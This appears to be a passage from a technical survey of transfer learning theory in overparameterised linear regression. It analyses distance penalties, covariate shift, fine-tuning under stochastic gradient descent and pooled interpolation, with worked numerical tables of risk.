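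### When the tasks are not related by a rotation

A rotation preserves all the information in the target coefficients, but other matrices may nearly erase some of it. Dar and colleagues tried an H that adds to each coefficient a weighted average of its neighbours, which smooths out rapid changes from one coefficient to the next. They compared a learner who knows H and uses it in the penalty with one who uses the identity matrix instead.

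The learner who knew H did well over a range of sizes, but their error rose as the model became highly overparameterised, and the learner who ignored H often did much better there. Ignoring H helped more when the averaging window was wider, even though a wider window moves H further from the identity.

This happens because the penalty undoes H. In a direction that the target data don't cover, the fit with H̃ = H is H⁻¹β̂_S. If H multiplies a coefficient by 0.1, the inverse multiplies the source model's error by 10 and the squared error by 100. As the number of features grows, the 64 target examples cover a smaller share of the directions, so they can correct fewer of these amplified errors.

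This example compares the choices in one direction that the target data miss, where the average squared target coefficient is 1. H multiplies the coefficient by h, and the source model estimates the result with an error variance of 0.2. The expected squared errors are below, with the best linear use of the source estimate in the last column.

| h | Penalty with H̃ = H | Penalty with H̃ = I | Guessing zero | Best linear use |
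|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.95 |

With H̃ = I, the learner uses hβ as if it were β, which adds error proportional to (1 − h)² but does not amplify the noise. The same trade-off appears in the general risk formula of Dar and colleagues, which covers any H, any H̃ and correlated target features. In that formula, H − H̃ adds to the source model's error, much as a model shift does, and small singular values of H̃ amplify that error.

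Ignoring H can hurt performance. In another experiment, H converted the target coefficients into frequencies and then averaged neighbouring frequencies. Each source coefficient then depended on all the target coefficients, so the source model was a poor direct guess for the target. The learner that used the true H did better than the one that ignored it, except at the very highest levels of overparameterisation.

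### The best linear estimator

Since the true H can make the penalty worse, the penalty cannot be the best way to use it. Dar and colleagues therefore derived the estimator with the lowest average squared error among all those that are linear in the target outputs and the source model. It stacks y_T and β̂_S into one vector u of n_T + p numbers and computes

E[βuᵀ | X_T] · (E[uuᵀ | X_T])⁻¹ · u, with β = β_T,

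where E[·] denotes an average and not the source model's error. This treats each of the source model's p coefficients as one more noisy measurement, with known correlations to the target coefficients and to the other measurements. If H nearly erases a coefficient, the corresponding measurement gets little weight instead of a large multiplier.

The general formula hides how the estimator behaves, but for isotropic features and a rotation H it reduces to something simple. The best linear estimator is then a distance penalty towards a scaled source model aβ̂_S, with

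a = ‖β_T‖² / (‖β_T‖² + ‖δ‖² + σ_S²p/(|p − n_S| − 1)).

The expected error of this scaled model is ‖β_T‖²(1 − a·min(1, n_S/p)). Substituting this for E in the earlier formulas gives the best α and the risk.

The scale a is always below 1, so the estimator shrinks the source model even when it is overparameterised and already too small on average. Shrinking still helps because, in the directions the source data cover, the coefficients are the right size on average but noisy, and no scaling can recover the components in the other directions.

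Adding two penalties, n_T αa‖b − β̂_S‖² and n_T α(1 − a)‖b‖², gives the same fit. The first pulls the target model towards the source model, and the second pulls it towards zero. Setting a = 0 gives plain ridge, and a = 1 gives the distance penalty. The error of the scaled source model is a quadratic function of the scale, so the distance penalty beats ridge exactly when the best scale is above one half. This is another form of the condition for beating ridge.

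In the worked example, the comparison is as follows.

| SSR | Best scale a | Tuned ridge, target only | Distance penalty | Best linear estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 4.32 | 3.06 | 2.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 4.32 | 3.27 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 4.32 | 5.16 | 3.45 |

At an SSR of 1, the distance penalty does worse than predicting zero, but the best linear estimator has a risk one fifth lower than ridge. The source model therefore contains useful information at that level of shift, and the distance penalty loses the benefit by pulling the estimate too strongly towards the source model.

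The inherited peak also disappears, because the scale a falls to zero as n_S approaches p and the estimator becomes tuned ridge. With 500 source examples and no model shift, its risk is 2.73, compared with 5.02 for the distance penalty.

In simulations by Dar and colleagues, the gap is largest in highly overparameterised settings where H is not a rotation, which is where the ordinary method declined. They conclude that keeping the target model close to the source model, as common intuition suggests, can be far from the best way to use the source.

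The best linear estimator needs much more information, however. The learner must know the covariance of the true target coefficients, the size of the model shift, the noise variance in both tasks, the number of source examples and H. In the worked example, H alone has 360,000 entries, too many to estimate from a single pair of tasks, so for general H the estimator is mainly a benchmark.

In the simple case, though, the learner needs only the two numbers a and α, and can choose them by cross-validation. Dar and colleagues suggest combining the two penalties in future work. Boharon and Dar later used cross-validation to choose a scale for the source models. This sometimes shrank the models further, mostly when they were underparameterised or few.

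### A better source model

Penalising the source model during its own training also removes the inherited peak. In the worked example without model shift, fitting the source model with tuned ridge instead of minimum-norm interpolation lowers E from 3.50 to 3.11 and the target risk from 3.06 to 2.73. With 600 source examples, where the original method has unbounded risk, a ridge source model gives a risk of 1.61.

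Some later papers fit the source model by ridge regression. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) studies a two-step procedure that fits ridge regression to the source data, then fits the target data with a ridge penalty centred on the source estimate. The tasks can differ in their coefficients, feature covariances and noise levels.

The best source penalty for transfer is generally different from the best one for the source task. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) proves this for large problems with isotropic features, for all but a negligible set of parameter values. In the worked example with an SSR of 0.1, the best total penalty for the source task is pσ_S²/‖β_S‖², or about 109, since ‖β_S‖² is 5.5 on average, while the penalty that minimises E is above 120. Training for the source task means fitting the model shift, which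 is part of the source signal but adds error on the target. A pretrained model tuned only on source data is therefore probably less useful to others than it could be.

Even a well-tuned source model loses information. Without model shift, tuned ridge on all 400 examples gives a risk of 2.59, lower than the 2.73 of the two-step method. Unlike the source inputs, the fitted coefficients don't show which directions the source data cover well, so the penalty has to be equally strong in every direction.

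The main pattern extends to other loss functions. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) studies regression with losses that limit the influence of outliers. Its numerical results suggest that transfer helps most when the two tasks' true coefficients are close and the source model's estimation error is small, and that the advantage over fitting the target task alone can vanish when the coefficients are far apart or the source error is large.

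## Training on source data alone when the inputs change, 2021 to 2026

So far the source and target inputs have had the same distribution, but in practice they often differ. A hospital may fit a model to patients aged 40 to 60 and then apply it to patients over 70, whose genes affect the disease in the same way but vary in a different pattern. This is covariate shift without model shift, meaning that both tasks have the same true coefficients β. In the extreme case the learner has no target examples, and the aim is to work out how well a model fitted to the source data predicts on the target inputs.

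### Where the target inputs enter the risk

Let Σ_S and Σ_T be the covariance matrices of the source and target inputs. The fitted coefficients β̂ depend only on the source data, so Σ_T does not affect them. The target risk, (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ_T(β̂ − β), weights the errors in those coefficients by Σ_T.

As before, sᵢ is the variance of the source inputs along the eigenvector vᵢ of Σ_S, wᵢ is the fraction of βᵢ that the fit recovers on average, and D is the sum of the squares wᵢ². Let tᵢ be the variance of the target inputs along vᵢ. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* gives the limiting risk when n_S and p grow together. If Σ_S and Σ_T share their eigenvectors, it is

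risk = m_T + V(σ² + m_S),

where

- m_T = Σ tᵢβᵢ²(1 − wᵢ)² is the missed signal, weighted by the target variances,
- m_S = Σ sᵢβᵢ²(1 − wᵢ)² is the same missed signal, weighted by the source variances,
- V = Σ (tᵢ/sᵢ)wᵢ² / (n_S − D).

The variance is σ²V and the bias is m_T + V·m_S. The missed signal leaves an error m_T on the target inputs and, as before, acts as noise in the fit, with a strength m_S set by the source inputs. V converts that noise into target risk. It depends on the ratio tᵢ/sᵢ, so errors add the most risk in directions where the target inputs vary much more than the source inputs did. If tᵢ = sᵢ in every direction, the formula reduces to the earlier one for correlated features.

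### One model, several target populations

In one version of the worked example, the inputs have 20 strong directions of variance 50 and 580 weak directions of variance 1. All the signal lies in the strong directions, the null risk on the source is 5, and the learner has the 300 source examples. The interpolator recovers 98% of each strong coefficient, so almost all of its risk is variance. A second version has 58,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, which keeps the total weak variance at 580 but spreads it over 100 times as many directions.

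| Target variances compared with the source | Null risk | Risk, 580 weak directions | Risk, 58,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 1.070 | 0.079 |
| Weak halved | 5 | 0.602 | 0.077 |
| Weak doubled | 5 | 2.005 | 0.084 |
| Strong doubled, weak halved | 10 | 0.737 | 0.151 |
| Strong halved, weak doubled | 2.5 | 1.938 | 0.047 |

With 580 weak directions, halving the variance of the target inputs in those directions lowers the risk, and doubling it raises the risk. Most of the noise the interpolator fitted is in its coefficients along the weak directions, so the target inputs' variance there determines how much that noise affects the predictions.

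Training on source data can give a lower risk than training on target data. With 580 weak directions, a learner with 300 examples from the target distribution would have a risk of about 1.07 or 1.08 in every row. When the target's weak variances are half the source's, the source examples give 0.60. The source inputs vary more in the weak directions, so fitting the noise takes smaller coefficients there, and those coefficients add less error on the target inputs, which vary less.

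In the last two rows, the effect on risk is opposite in the two versions. Doubling the strong variances and halving the weak ones lowers the risk when there are 580 weak directions and raises it when there are 58,000.

### Beneficial and harmful shifts

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, explain this reversal. They assume that the source covariance nearly satisfies the conditions for benign overfitting, with k strong directions and many weak ones, and that Σ_S and Σ_T share their eigenvectors. Suppose the shift multiplies the strong variances by a and the weak ones by b. Their bounds then put the variance, up to constants, at

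σ²(a·k/n_S + b·n_S/R),

where R is the effective rank of the weak directions from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. They call a shift beneficial if the risk on the target is lower than on the source, and malignant if it is higher.

If a and b are both at most 1, the variance cannot rise, and if both are at least 1, it cannot fall. If one is above 1 and the other below, the outcome depends on which term is larger. Mallinar and colleagues call the model mildly overparameterised when n_S/R is much larger than k/n_S multiplied by |a − 1|/|1 − b|, in which case the weak directions determine whether the variance rises or falls. They call it severely overparameterised when n_S/R is much smaller than that, in which case the strong directions do. In the table, k/n_S is 0.067 in both versions, while n_S/R is 0.52 with 580 weak directions and 0.005 with 58,000.

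Mallinar and colleagues found the same switch in simulations with 60 examples and 10 strong directions. They doubled the variance in the strong directions, cut it to a tenth in the weak ones, and increased the number of features. The change in variance lowered the risk just past the interpolation threshold but raised it when there were many more features.

They also tested linear interpolators on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, which they reduced to two classes. Blurring the test images, which removes variance, made the predictions more accurate than on the original images. Adding random noise, which increases variance in the weak directions, made them worse. The experiment breaks two assumptions of the theory, because blurring and noise change the eigenvectors and no linear model generated the labels.

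The term "beneficial" can mislead because the definition compares one model's risk on two sets of inputs. A shift can qualify simply because the target inputs vary less, which also lowers the risk of predicting zero. In the last row of the table, for example, the shift halves this null risk.

### Shifts in any direction

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) dropped the requirement that the source and target covariances share eigenvectors. Its bound on the risk of ridge regression, including the interpolator, multiplies each part of the existing single-distribution bounds by a factor for the shift. In the strong directions, the factor measures how much larger the target variance is than the source variance. In the weak directions, only the overall size of the target covariance matters.

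The source must therefore still have many weak directions, none of which dominates, but the target's weak variance may sit in a few directions or in many, as long as its total is not much larger than the source's. When the source has many weak directions, the training inputs cover so little of the weak space that a new input is almost perpendicular to all of them, however the target inputs vary.

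Ridge regression does badly when the target inputs vary a lot in directions where the source inputs vary little. Tang and colleagues construct a source with k strong directions of variance 1 and about √n_S weak directions with variance of order 1/√n_S. All the signal is in the strong directions, and the target inputs have variance 1 in every direction. They prove that no ridge penalty brings the target risk below a constant times 1/√n_S, although ridge regression reaches order 1/n_S when there is no shift.

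A rough calculation gives the same rate. With a large total penalty Λ, the noise in each weak direction has variance of about σ²√n_S/Λ². There are about √n_S such directions, so together they contribute about σ²n_S/Λ² to the error. The penalty also shrinks the strong coefficients, which adds about ‖β‖²Λ²/n_S². Increasing Λ reduces the first term but increases the second. The two are of the same order when Λ is about n_S^(3/4), and both are then of order 1/√n_S.

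Principal component regression avoids the trade-off. It estimates the k strongest directions from the inputs, fits least squares in those directions only, and sets the other coefficients to zero. The weak coefficients then contain almost no noise for the target inputs to magnify, and the risk in this example falls at the rate 1/n_S. The method needs a clear gap between the strong and weak variances, and the guarantee assumes that the weak directions carry no signal, since the method would discard it.

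*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) studies which changes to a covariance matrix preserve benign overfitting, and measures the size of a change by how far it moves the logarithms of the eigenvalues. It finds that adding a few eigenvalues as large as a million changes the variance only in proportion to how many are added. This holds when the training and test inputs change together, because the model then learns the new strong directions from the training data. Under covariate shift only the test inputs change, and raising the target variance along one weak direction in the table's first version to a million would raise the risk by about 1,600.

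### Whether more parameters protect against a shift

In plain linear regression, adding parameters also adds input features, so the data change as the model grows. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) used a model that can grow while its input features stay the same. It passes the inputs through random weights and a fixed nonlinear function, then fits coefficients only on the resulting random features, whose number can be increased freely. They assume Gaussian inputs and a true coefficient vector that points in a random direction, and they derive the exact risk as the numbers of examples, input features and random features grow together.

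They also define when one shift is harder than another. A shift is easy if the ratio tᵢ/sᵢ rises with sᵢ, so that the target emphasises the directions that the source data cover best, and the total variance does not increase. It is hard if the ratio falls with sᵢ and the total variance does not decrease. Many shifts are neither, and their ranking can depend on the model. If the total variance stays the same, a harder shift never gives lower bias. It never gives lower risk either if the noise in the source outputs is small enough.

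Past the interpolation threshold, without a ridge penalty, the risk falls or stays level as random features are added. The gap between the risk under a hard shift and the risk without one also narrows or stays level. Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that, as the number of random features varies, the risk under a shift is a linear function of the risk without one, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones, if the total variance does not change. They offer this as an explanation for a pattern in CIFAR-10 image classifiers, where an extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test images tended to come with 1.7 extra points on a newer set. Those classifiers were neural networks, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

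Mallinar and colleagues reach a more limited conclusion for linear interpolators. The risk still goes to zero under a shift if the multiplier a for the strong directions is much smaller than n_S/k and the multiplier b for the weak ones is much smaller than R/n_S. More overparameterisation raises R, so it increases tolerance only to shifts in the weak directions. In the version with 58,000 weak directions, doubling the weak variances raises the risk by 6%, but doubling the strong ones nearly doubles the risk, even if the weak ones halve.

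### The best ridge penalty for other inputs

If the coefficients are random and equally large on average in all directions, the best penalty is still λ* = γσ²/‖β‖², with γ = p/n_S, whatever the target covariance. The Bayesian argument for λ* carries over because the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error under any weighting of the directions. Cross-validation on source data therefore still finds the right penalty. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the corresponding result for infinitely many random features. With finitely many, a penalty tuned on the source inputs could leave a peak in the target risk under hard shifts, and tuning it on the target inputs removed the peak.

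For a particular coefficient vector, the best penalty depends on the target inputs and can be negative even if the source features are isotropic, which cannot happen without a shift. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* proves that with isotropic source features and p > n_S the best penalty is negative if

βᵀΣ_Tβ / t̄ > ‖β‖² + (γ/(γ − 1))³σ²,

where t̄ is the average target variance over all directions. The left-hand side is large when the target inputs vary more along β than in other directions. In the worked example with 300 source examples, γ is 2 and the right-hand side is 5 + 8 = 13. The best penalty is therefore negative once the target inputs vary more than 2.6 times as much along β as on average.

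Suppose they vary five times as much and t̄ is 1, so the null risk on the target is 25. The limiting formula gives the following.

| Model fitted to 300 source examples | Risk on source inputs | Risk on target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 0.4 (best for the source) | 3.11 | 10.84 |
| Interpolator, λ = 0 | 3.50 | 8.50 |
| Ridge, λ = −0.086 (best for the target) | 4.15 | 8.14 |

The interpolator already halves every coefficient on average. Shrinking a little more is worthwhile on the source inputs because it removes noise. The missed signal adds five times as much error on the target inputs, while the error from noise is unchanged, so the learner should shrink less.

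Multiplying the whole fitted vector by a constant is another way to undo shrinkage. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) gives conditions under which inflating the minimum-norm interpolator lowers its error, and a way to estimate the best constant by splitting the data. In this example the best constant for the target inputs is about 1.47, which lowers the risk from 8.50 to 6.62, a much larger reduction than the negative penalty gives. The best constant for the source inputs is 0.71, so a learner who estimated it from source data would shrink the vector instead of inflating it.

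When there are fewer features than source examples, the best penalty is never negative under covariate shift alone, but it can be under model shift. For example, if the target's coefficients are twice the source's, a negative penalty can help by lengthening the fitted vector, bringing it closer to the target's. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* also reports a test that used ridge regression to predict the value of MNIST digits, with some digits removed from the test set. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, zero without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

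In that test the researchers could compute the best penalty because they had the target labels. The paper does not give a way to choose it without them, and a learner cannot work out from source data alone how the target inputs line up with β. With unlabelled target inputs, the learner can estimate Σ_T and use the source model to estimate roughly how those inputs line up with β. Without them, the learner has no basis for choosing a negative penalty.

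### How many source examples replace one target example

With more examples than features, ordinary least squares has a simple exchange rate. Tripuraneni and colleagues give its risk under covariate shift as

σ²p/(n_S − p − 1) · ρ̄,

where ρ̄ is the average of tᵢ/sᵢ. The same formula with ρ̄ = 1 gives the risk of training on target data. In large problems, source data therefore match n_T target examples when n_S − p = ρ̄(n_T − p). If the target features all have variance 1, while half the source features have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, ρ̄ is 1.33. Replacing 1,200 target examples in the worked example then takes about 1,400 source examples.

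Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, worked out the rate for overparameterised models trained by stochastic gradient descent. The weights start at zero. Training makes one update per source example in a single pass, and may then continue with the target examples. The step size halves at regular intervals.

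Each source step multiplies the average remaining error in direction i by 1 − h·sᵢ, where h is the step size. After n_S steps, and ignoring logarithms, the model has learned the directions with sᵢ above about 1/(h·n_S) and has hardly moved in the others. Noise then adds, up to constants,

(σ²/n_S)·[Σ tᵢ/sᵢ over learned directions + (h·n_S)²·Σ tᵢsᵢ over the others].

This has the same form as the variance bound of Mallinar and colleagues, except that the step size and the number of steps replace the implicit penalty.

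Wu and colleagues compare this with the risk from n_T target examples and a well-tuned step size. If the covariances share eigenvectors and the SNR is bounded, source data alone match it up to a constant factor once n_S reaches the order of

n_T²·ρ/d,

again ignoring logarithms. Here ρ is the largest ratio tᵢ/sᵢ among the directions that the target data would have taught, and d is the effective number of those directions. For 100 target examples with ρ = 1 and d = 10, that is about 1,000 source examples. The square makes this look like a poor rate, but it is a guarantee for a whole class of problems. If the two distributions are identical, 100 source examples are enough.

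The ratio ρ matters more than the square, because it has no upper limit. As sᵢ approaches zero in a direction that matters for the target, the required number of source examples grows without bound. If sᵢ is exactly zero, no number is enough, because the model's coefficient in that direction stays at its starting value of zero and the risk always includes tᵢβᵢ². Suppose 60 of the 600 genes in the worked example never vary among the source patients and carry a tenth of the signal. The target risk stays at 0.5 or above, however many source patients the geneticist adds. Wu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every direction has some source variance, so their pretrained model learns the true coefficients in the limit. Model shift creates a similar floor, since the risk tends to δᵀΣ_Tδ with unlimited source data.

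### What a few target examples add

As Kim and colleagues point out, learners usually have at least a few target examples. Wu and colleagues show that fine-tuning on these examples relaxes the condition on the source. The ratio ρ then leaves out the strongest target directions, which the model can learn from the target examples alone, so the source data need to cover only the intermediate ones.

Their example of the gain has two coefficients equal to 1 and the rest zero. The target inputs have variance 1 along the first direction and √ε along the second and many others, where ε is the risk the learner wants to reach. The source inputs have variance ε² along the first direction, 1 along the second and none elsewhere. The numbers of examples needed, up to constants, are

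- target data only: ε^(−1.5),
- source data only: ε^(−2),
- both: about ε^(−1) of each, times logarithmic factors.

Training on target data alone is inefficient because about 2/√ε directions have the same variance as the second one, and the model fits noise in all of them. With source data alone, the model learns the first direction very slowly. When both are used, the model learns the second direction from the source data and the first from the target data, with target steps too small to disturb the other directions.

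The advantage is asymptotic. With all constants set to 1, the logarithms cancel it until ε falls to about 0.0001, at which point either approach needs around a million examples.

In simulations with 200 features, Wu and colleagues reversed the order of the source covariance's top 5, 10 or 20 eigenvalues to vary how well its strong directions matched the target's. With 5 reversed, source data alone did as well as target data. With 10 reversed, source data alone did clearly worse, but a small number of target examples closed the gap. With 20 reversed, a model pretrained on 5,000 source examples needed almost as many target examples as one trained from scratch.

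These rates hold for plain stochastic gradient descent, and other algorithms may need less data. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) studies which methods have the lowest worst-case risk in the same setting. It emphasises preconditioning, which rescales the input directions so that a method can treat those with low source variance differently from those with high source variance. Rescaling can speed up learning in low-variance directions, but the source data contain no information about directions in which the source inputs never vary.

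## Training one interpolator on source and target data together, 2020 to 2026

Pooling fits one coefficient vector to all n = n_S + n_T source and target examples, whereas copying and distance penalties use only a fitted source model. The trade-off is simplest when the target data alone have more examples than features, a case that Yang and colleagues analysed in 2020.

### Pooling when the target has enough examples

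Yang and colleagues start from a linear neural network in which the two tasks share one hidden layer but have separate output weights. If the hidden layer has two or more units, the network can fit each task separately, and its target model is the same as least squares on the target data alone. With a single unit, the tasks share one coefficient vector up to a scale factor. When the model shift is small compared with what the tasks have in common, the two scale factors are nearly equal, and the network gives nearly the same estimate as pooling the data.

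Least squares on the target data has no bias, and its risk tends to σ²p/(n_T − p). Pooling always lowers the variance, but it adds bias if the true coefficients differ. For isotropic features its risk tends to

σ²p/(n − p) + ‖δ‖² · n_S[n_S(n − p) + p·n_T] / [n²(n − p)].

If n_T is at least 3p, there are three cases:

- When ‖δ‖² is at most σ²p/(n_T − p), any number of source examples helps.
- When ‖δ‖² lies between that value and σ²n_T/(n_T − p), source examples help up to a certain number and then do harm.
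- When ‖δ‖² is above σ²n_T/(n_T − p), even one source example does harm.

The lower limit is the risk of fitting the target data alone. With unlimited source data, the pooled fit approaches β_S, whose target risk is ‖δ‖², so pooling helps only if ‖δ‖² is below the target-only risk. The upper limit is the value of ‖δ‖² at which the first source example adds as much bias, ‖δ‖²p/(n_T(n_T − p)), as it removes variance, σ²p/(n_T − p)².

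If the worked example had 1,800 target examples, they would give a risk of 0.5 on their own. Adding any number of source examples would lower this risk if the SSR were 0.1 or less, and no number would lower it if the SSR were 0.3 or more. At an SSR of 0.2, the pooled risk falls to 0.458 with about 700 source examples, returns to 0.5 with 1,800, and tends to 1 as more are added.

Yang and colleagues therefore suggest adding source data in stages and stopping when performance on the target drops. On 15 pairings of text classification datasets, using neural networks with a shared layer, this took 65% less computation than ordinary training and kept the same accuracy. The journal version, *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2025), shows that using fewer source examples when the shift is large achieves the minimax rate, which is the best worst-case risk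 any method can guarantee, up to constant factors.

### Why weighting the datasets changes nothing

Song and colleagues study the shortest exact fit to both datasets when even the combined data have fewer examples than features.

Giving a distrusted source a much smaller weight than the target does not change the pooled interpolator. For any positive weights w_S and w_T, the loss w_S‖y_S − X_S b‖² + w_T‖y_T − X_T b‖² is zero exactly when b fits both datasets, so the shortest vector that minimises it is always the same.

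In the tiny case, the target example is x = (1, 2) with y = 5. Suppose the source example is x = (1, 0) with y = 3. Only the vector (3, 1) fits both, even if the source example has a weight of 0.001. Gradient descent from zero reaches this vector for any positive weights, because the weights change the size of each example's correction but not its direction. A small source weight only slows the fitting of the source example.

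Example weights affect the fit if the learner stops early or adds a ridge penalty. A learner that must fit the data exactly can reduce the source's influence only by leaving out source examples.

### The three parts of the risk

For isotropic features, the pooled risk can be derived from the single-task formula. The source outputs are X_S β_T + X_S δ plus noise, so the pooled data look like n target examples, the first n_S of which carry an additional error X_S δ. The error of the pooled fit then has three parts.

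The first is the part of β_T outside the span of all n inputs, with expected squared length ‖β_T‖²(1 − n/p). The second is the shortest vector that reproduces the noise, and its squared length tends to σ²n/(p − n). Both are the same as for a single task with n examples.

The third part comes from the model shift. It is the shortest vector v that predicts X_S δ on the source examples and zero on the target examples. To fit the source examples, v must equal P_S δ plus some vector w perpendicular to the source inputs, where P_S is the projection onto the span of those inputs. The vector w must also cancel the predictions that P_S δ makes on the target examples.

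For Gaussian features, these unwanted predictions behave like independent noise with variance ‖P_S δ‖². The vector w can use only the p − n_S directions that the source inputs leave free. The formula for fitting noise therefore applies, with n_T examples and p − n_S features, and the squared length of w tends to ‖P_S δ‖²·n_T/(p − n). Since ‖P_S δ‖² averages (n_S/p)‖δ‖², the shift adds

(n_S/p) · (p − n_S)/(p − n) · ‖δ‖².

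Copying the whole source model would add only (n_S/p)‖δ‖² to the error. Pooling the data multiplies this by (p − n_S)/(p − n), because one vector must fit two datasets with different true coefficients. In the worked example this factor is 1.5, so including the 100 target examples increases the error from the shift by 50%.

The missed signal is perpendicular to every input, while v lies in their span, so the two don't interact. With isotropic features the angle between the two tasks' coefficients therefore makes no difference, and the risk is

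‖β_T‖²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n) + ‖δ‖² · n_S(p − n_S)/(p(p − n)).

| Fit in the worked example | Missed signal | Noise | Shift | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data alone | 4.17 | 0.20 | 0 | 4.37 |
| Pooled, SSR 0 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.67 |
| Pooled, SSR 0.1 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.38 | 4.04 |
| Pooled, SSR 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 4.42 |

Here pooling reduces the missed signal and increases the variance, whereas with more target examples than features it reduces the variance.

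Missing features that are independent of the measured ones add noise to the outputs of both tasks. Missing target features also add an error of their own, as they do with a single task. Each unit of missing signal adds n_S/(p − n) to the error if it is in the source and (p − n_S)/(p − n) if it is in the target. With 300 source examples, 100 target examples and 600 features, both equal 1.5. Missing target features add more error than missing source features when there are fewer than 300 source examples, and less when there are more. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

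They also extend their theorem to several source datasets. Disagreement between the sources then adds error as well, because an exact fit cannot average it out. Suppose the 300 source samples in the worked example come from two sources of 150, each with ‖δ‖² = 0.5. If both sources differ from the target in the same way, the shift adds 0.38, as before. If their shifts are perpendicular it adds 0.56, and if they are opposite it adds 0.75.

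### When pooling beats the target data alone

Comparing the pooled risk with the risk of the target-only interpolator gives the condition that Song and colleagues prove. Pooling wins when

SSR < (p − n)/(p − n_S) − p²/((p − n_S)(p − n_T)·SNR).

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.667 − 0.480 = 0.187, so pooling helps at an SSR of 0.1 and hurts at 0.2. Less noise would raise this limit on the SSR, but never above 0.667.

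The right-hand side is zero or negative when

SNR ≤ p²/((p − n)(p − n_T)),

which is 3.6 here. Below that value, pooling raises the target risk even if the two tasks are identical. In simulations with the worked example's sizes, Song and colleagues mapped where the pooled interpolator won most of 100 trials, and the boundary followed the formula closely.

The target-only interpolator is a weak baseline, though, because it misses five sixths of the signal. In the worked example, copying the whole source model gives a risk of 3.50 + 2.5·SSR, and pooling gives 3.67 + 3.75·SSR. Training on the 300 source examples alone therefore gives a lower risk than pooling them with the target data at every SSR.

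Predicting zero beats the target-only interpolator when the SNR is at most 1.2, and any pooled interpolator then does worse still. Even at an SNR of 5, the pooled fit beats predicting zero only if the SSR is below about 0.36. Song and colleagues report that at an SNR of 1, predicting zero won for every source size in the overparameterised regime. They warn against treating a win over the target-only fit as useful transfer in such cases.

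### Pooling with a ridge penalty

Pooling identical tasks can raise the risk only by moving the fit closer to the interpolation threshold, here from γ = 6 to γ = 1.5. A tuned ridge penalty again lowers the pooled risk, from 3.67 to 2.59.

Song and colleagues also derive the risk of pooled ridge regression under model shift. The table shows the risk from their formula for the worked example, with the shift perpendicular to the target coefficients and the best penalty for each SSR.

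| SSR | Pooled interpolator | Tuned ridge, target only | Tuned ridge, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.67 | 4.32 | 2.59 |
| 0.1 | 4.04 | 4.32 | 2.74 |
| 0.5 | 5.54 | 4.32 | 3.21 |
| 1 | 7.42 | 4.32 | 3.60 |

At an SSR of 1, pooling with exact fitting gives a risk well above the null risk of 5, while pooling with a tuned ridge penalty is still better than using the target data alone. Ridge doesn't have to fit contradictory examples exactly, and its best total penalty grows with the shift, from 120 when the tasks are identical to roughly 500 at an SSR of 1. At an SSR of 0.1, its risk is 2.74, compared with 2.92 for the best linear estimator that uses only the fitted source model.

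With a penalty, the direction of the shift matters even for isotropic features. Ridge shrinks the coefficients, so a source whose coefficients are somewhat larger than the target's partly offsets the shrinkage. The penalty also makes the fit depend again on how the two datasets are weighted. Yang and colleagues tuned both a source weight and a ridge penalty on separate validation data, in simulations with 50 features and 100 examples of each task. This pooled fit had a lower risk than target-only least squares, target-only ridge and a weighted average of the two separate fits.

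### Correlated features and the direction of the shift

The general theorem of Song and colleagues covers features with any shared covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay bounded and away from zero. The input variances sᵢ, the signal components βᵢ, the recovered fractions wᵢ and the sum D of their squares are as before, with wᵢ now for a fit to n examples, and δᵢ is the component of δ along eigenvector i. With V = D/(n − D), the pooled risk is the sum of

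- noise: σ²V,
- missed signal: (1 + V)·Σ sᵢβᵢ²(1 − wᵢ)²,
- shift: Σ sᵢδᵢ²·[(n_S/n)²(wᵢ² + V(1 − wᵢ)²) + (n_S n_T/n²)V],
- interaction: −2(n_S/n)·Σ sᵢβᵢδᵢ(1 − wᵢ)(wᵢ − V(1 − wᵢ)).

The proof assumes Gaussian features, and a separate result extends it to other feature distributions. With isotropic features, wᵢ equals V(1 − wᵢ) in every direction, so the interaction vanishes.

The interaction returns when the inputs have even a single strong direction. Song and colleagues analyse a spiked covariance, in which the inputs have variance 1 + α along one direction and variance 1 along all the others. One such direction among hundreds doesn't change the noise term, but it makes the other terms depend on how the target coefficients and the shift align with it.

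The next table uses the worked example's sizes, an SSR of 0.1 and a variance of 5 along the strong direction.

| Target coefficients | Shift | Target data alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to it | Perpendicular to it | 4.37 | 4.04 |
| Along it | Perpendicular to it | 7.70 | 2.99 |
| Perpendicular to it | Along it | 4.37 | 5.79 |
| Along it | Along it, source larger | 7.70 | 3.96 |
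| Along it | Along it, source smaller | 7.70 | 5.53 |

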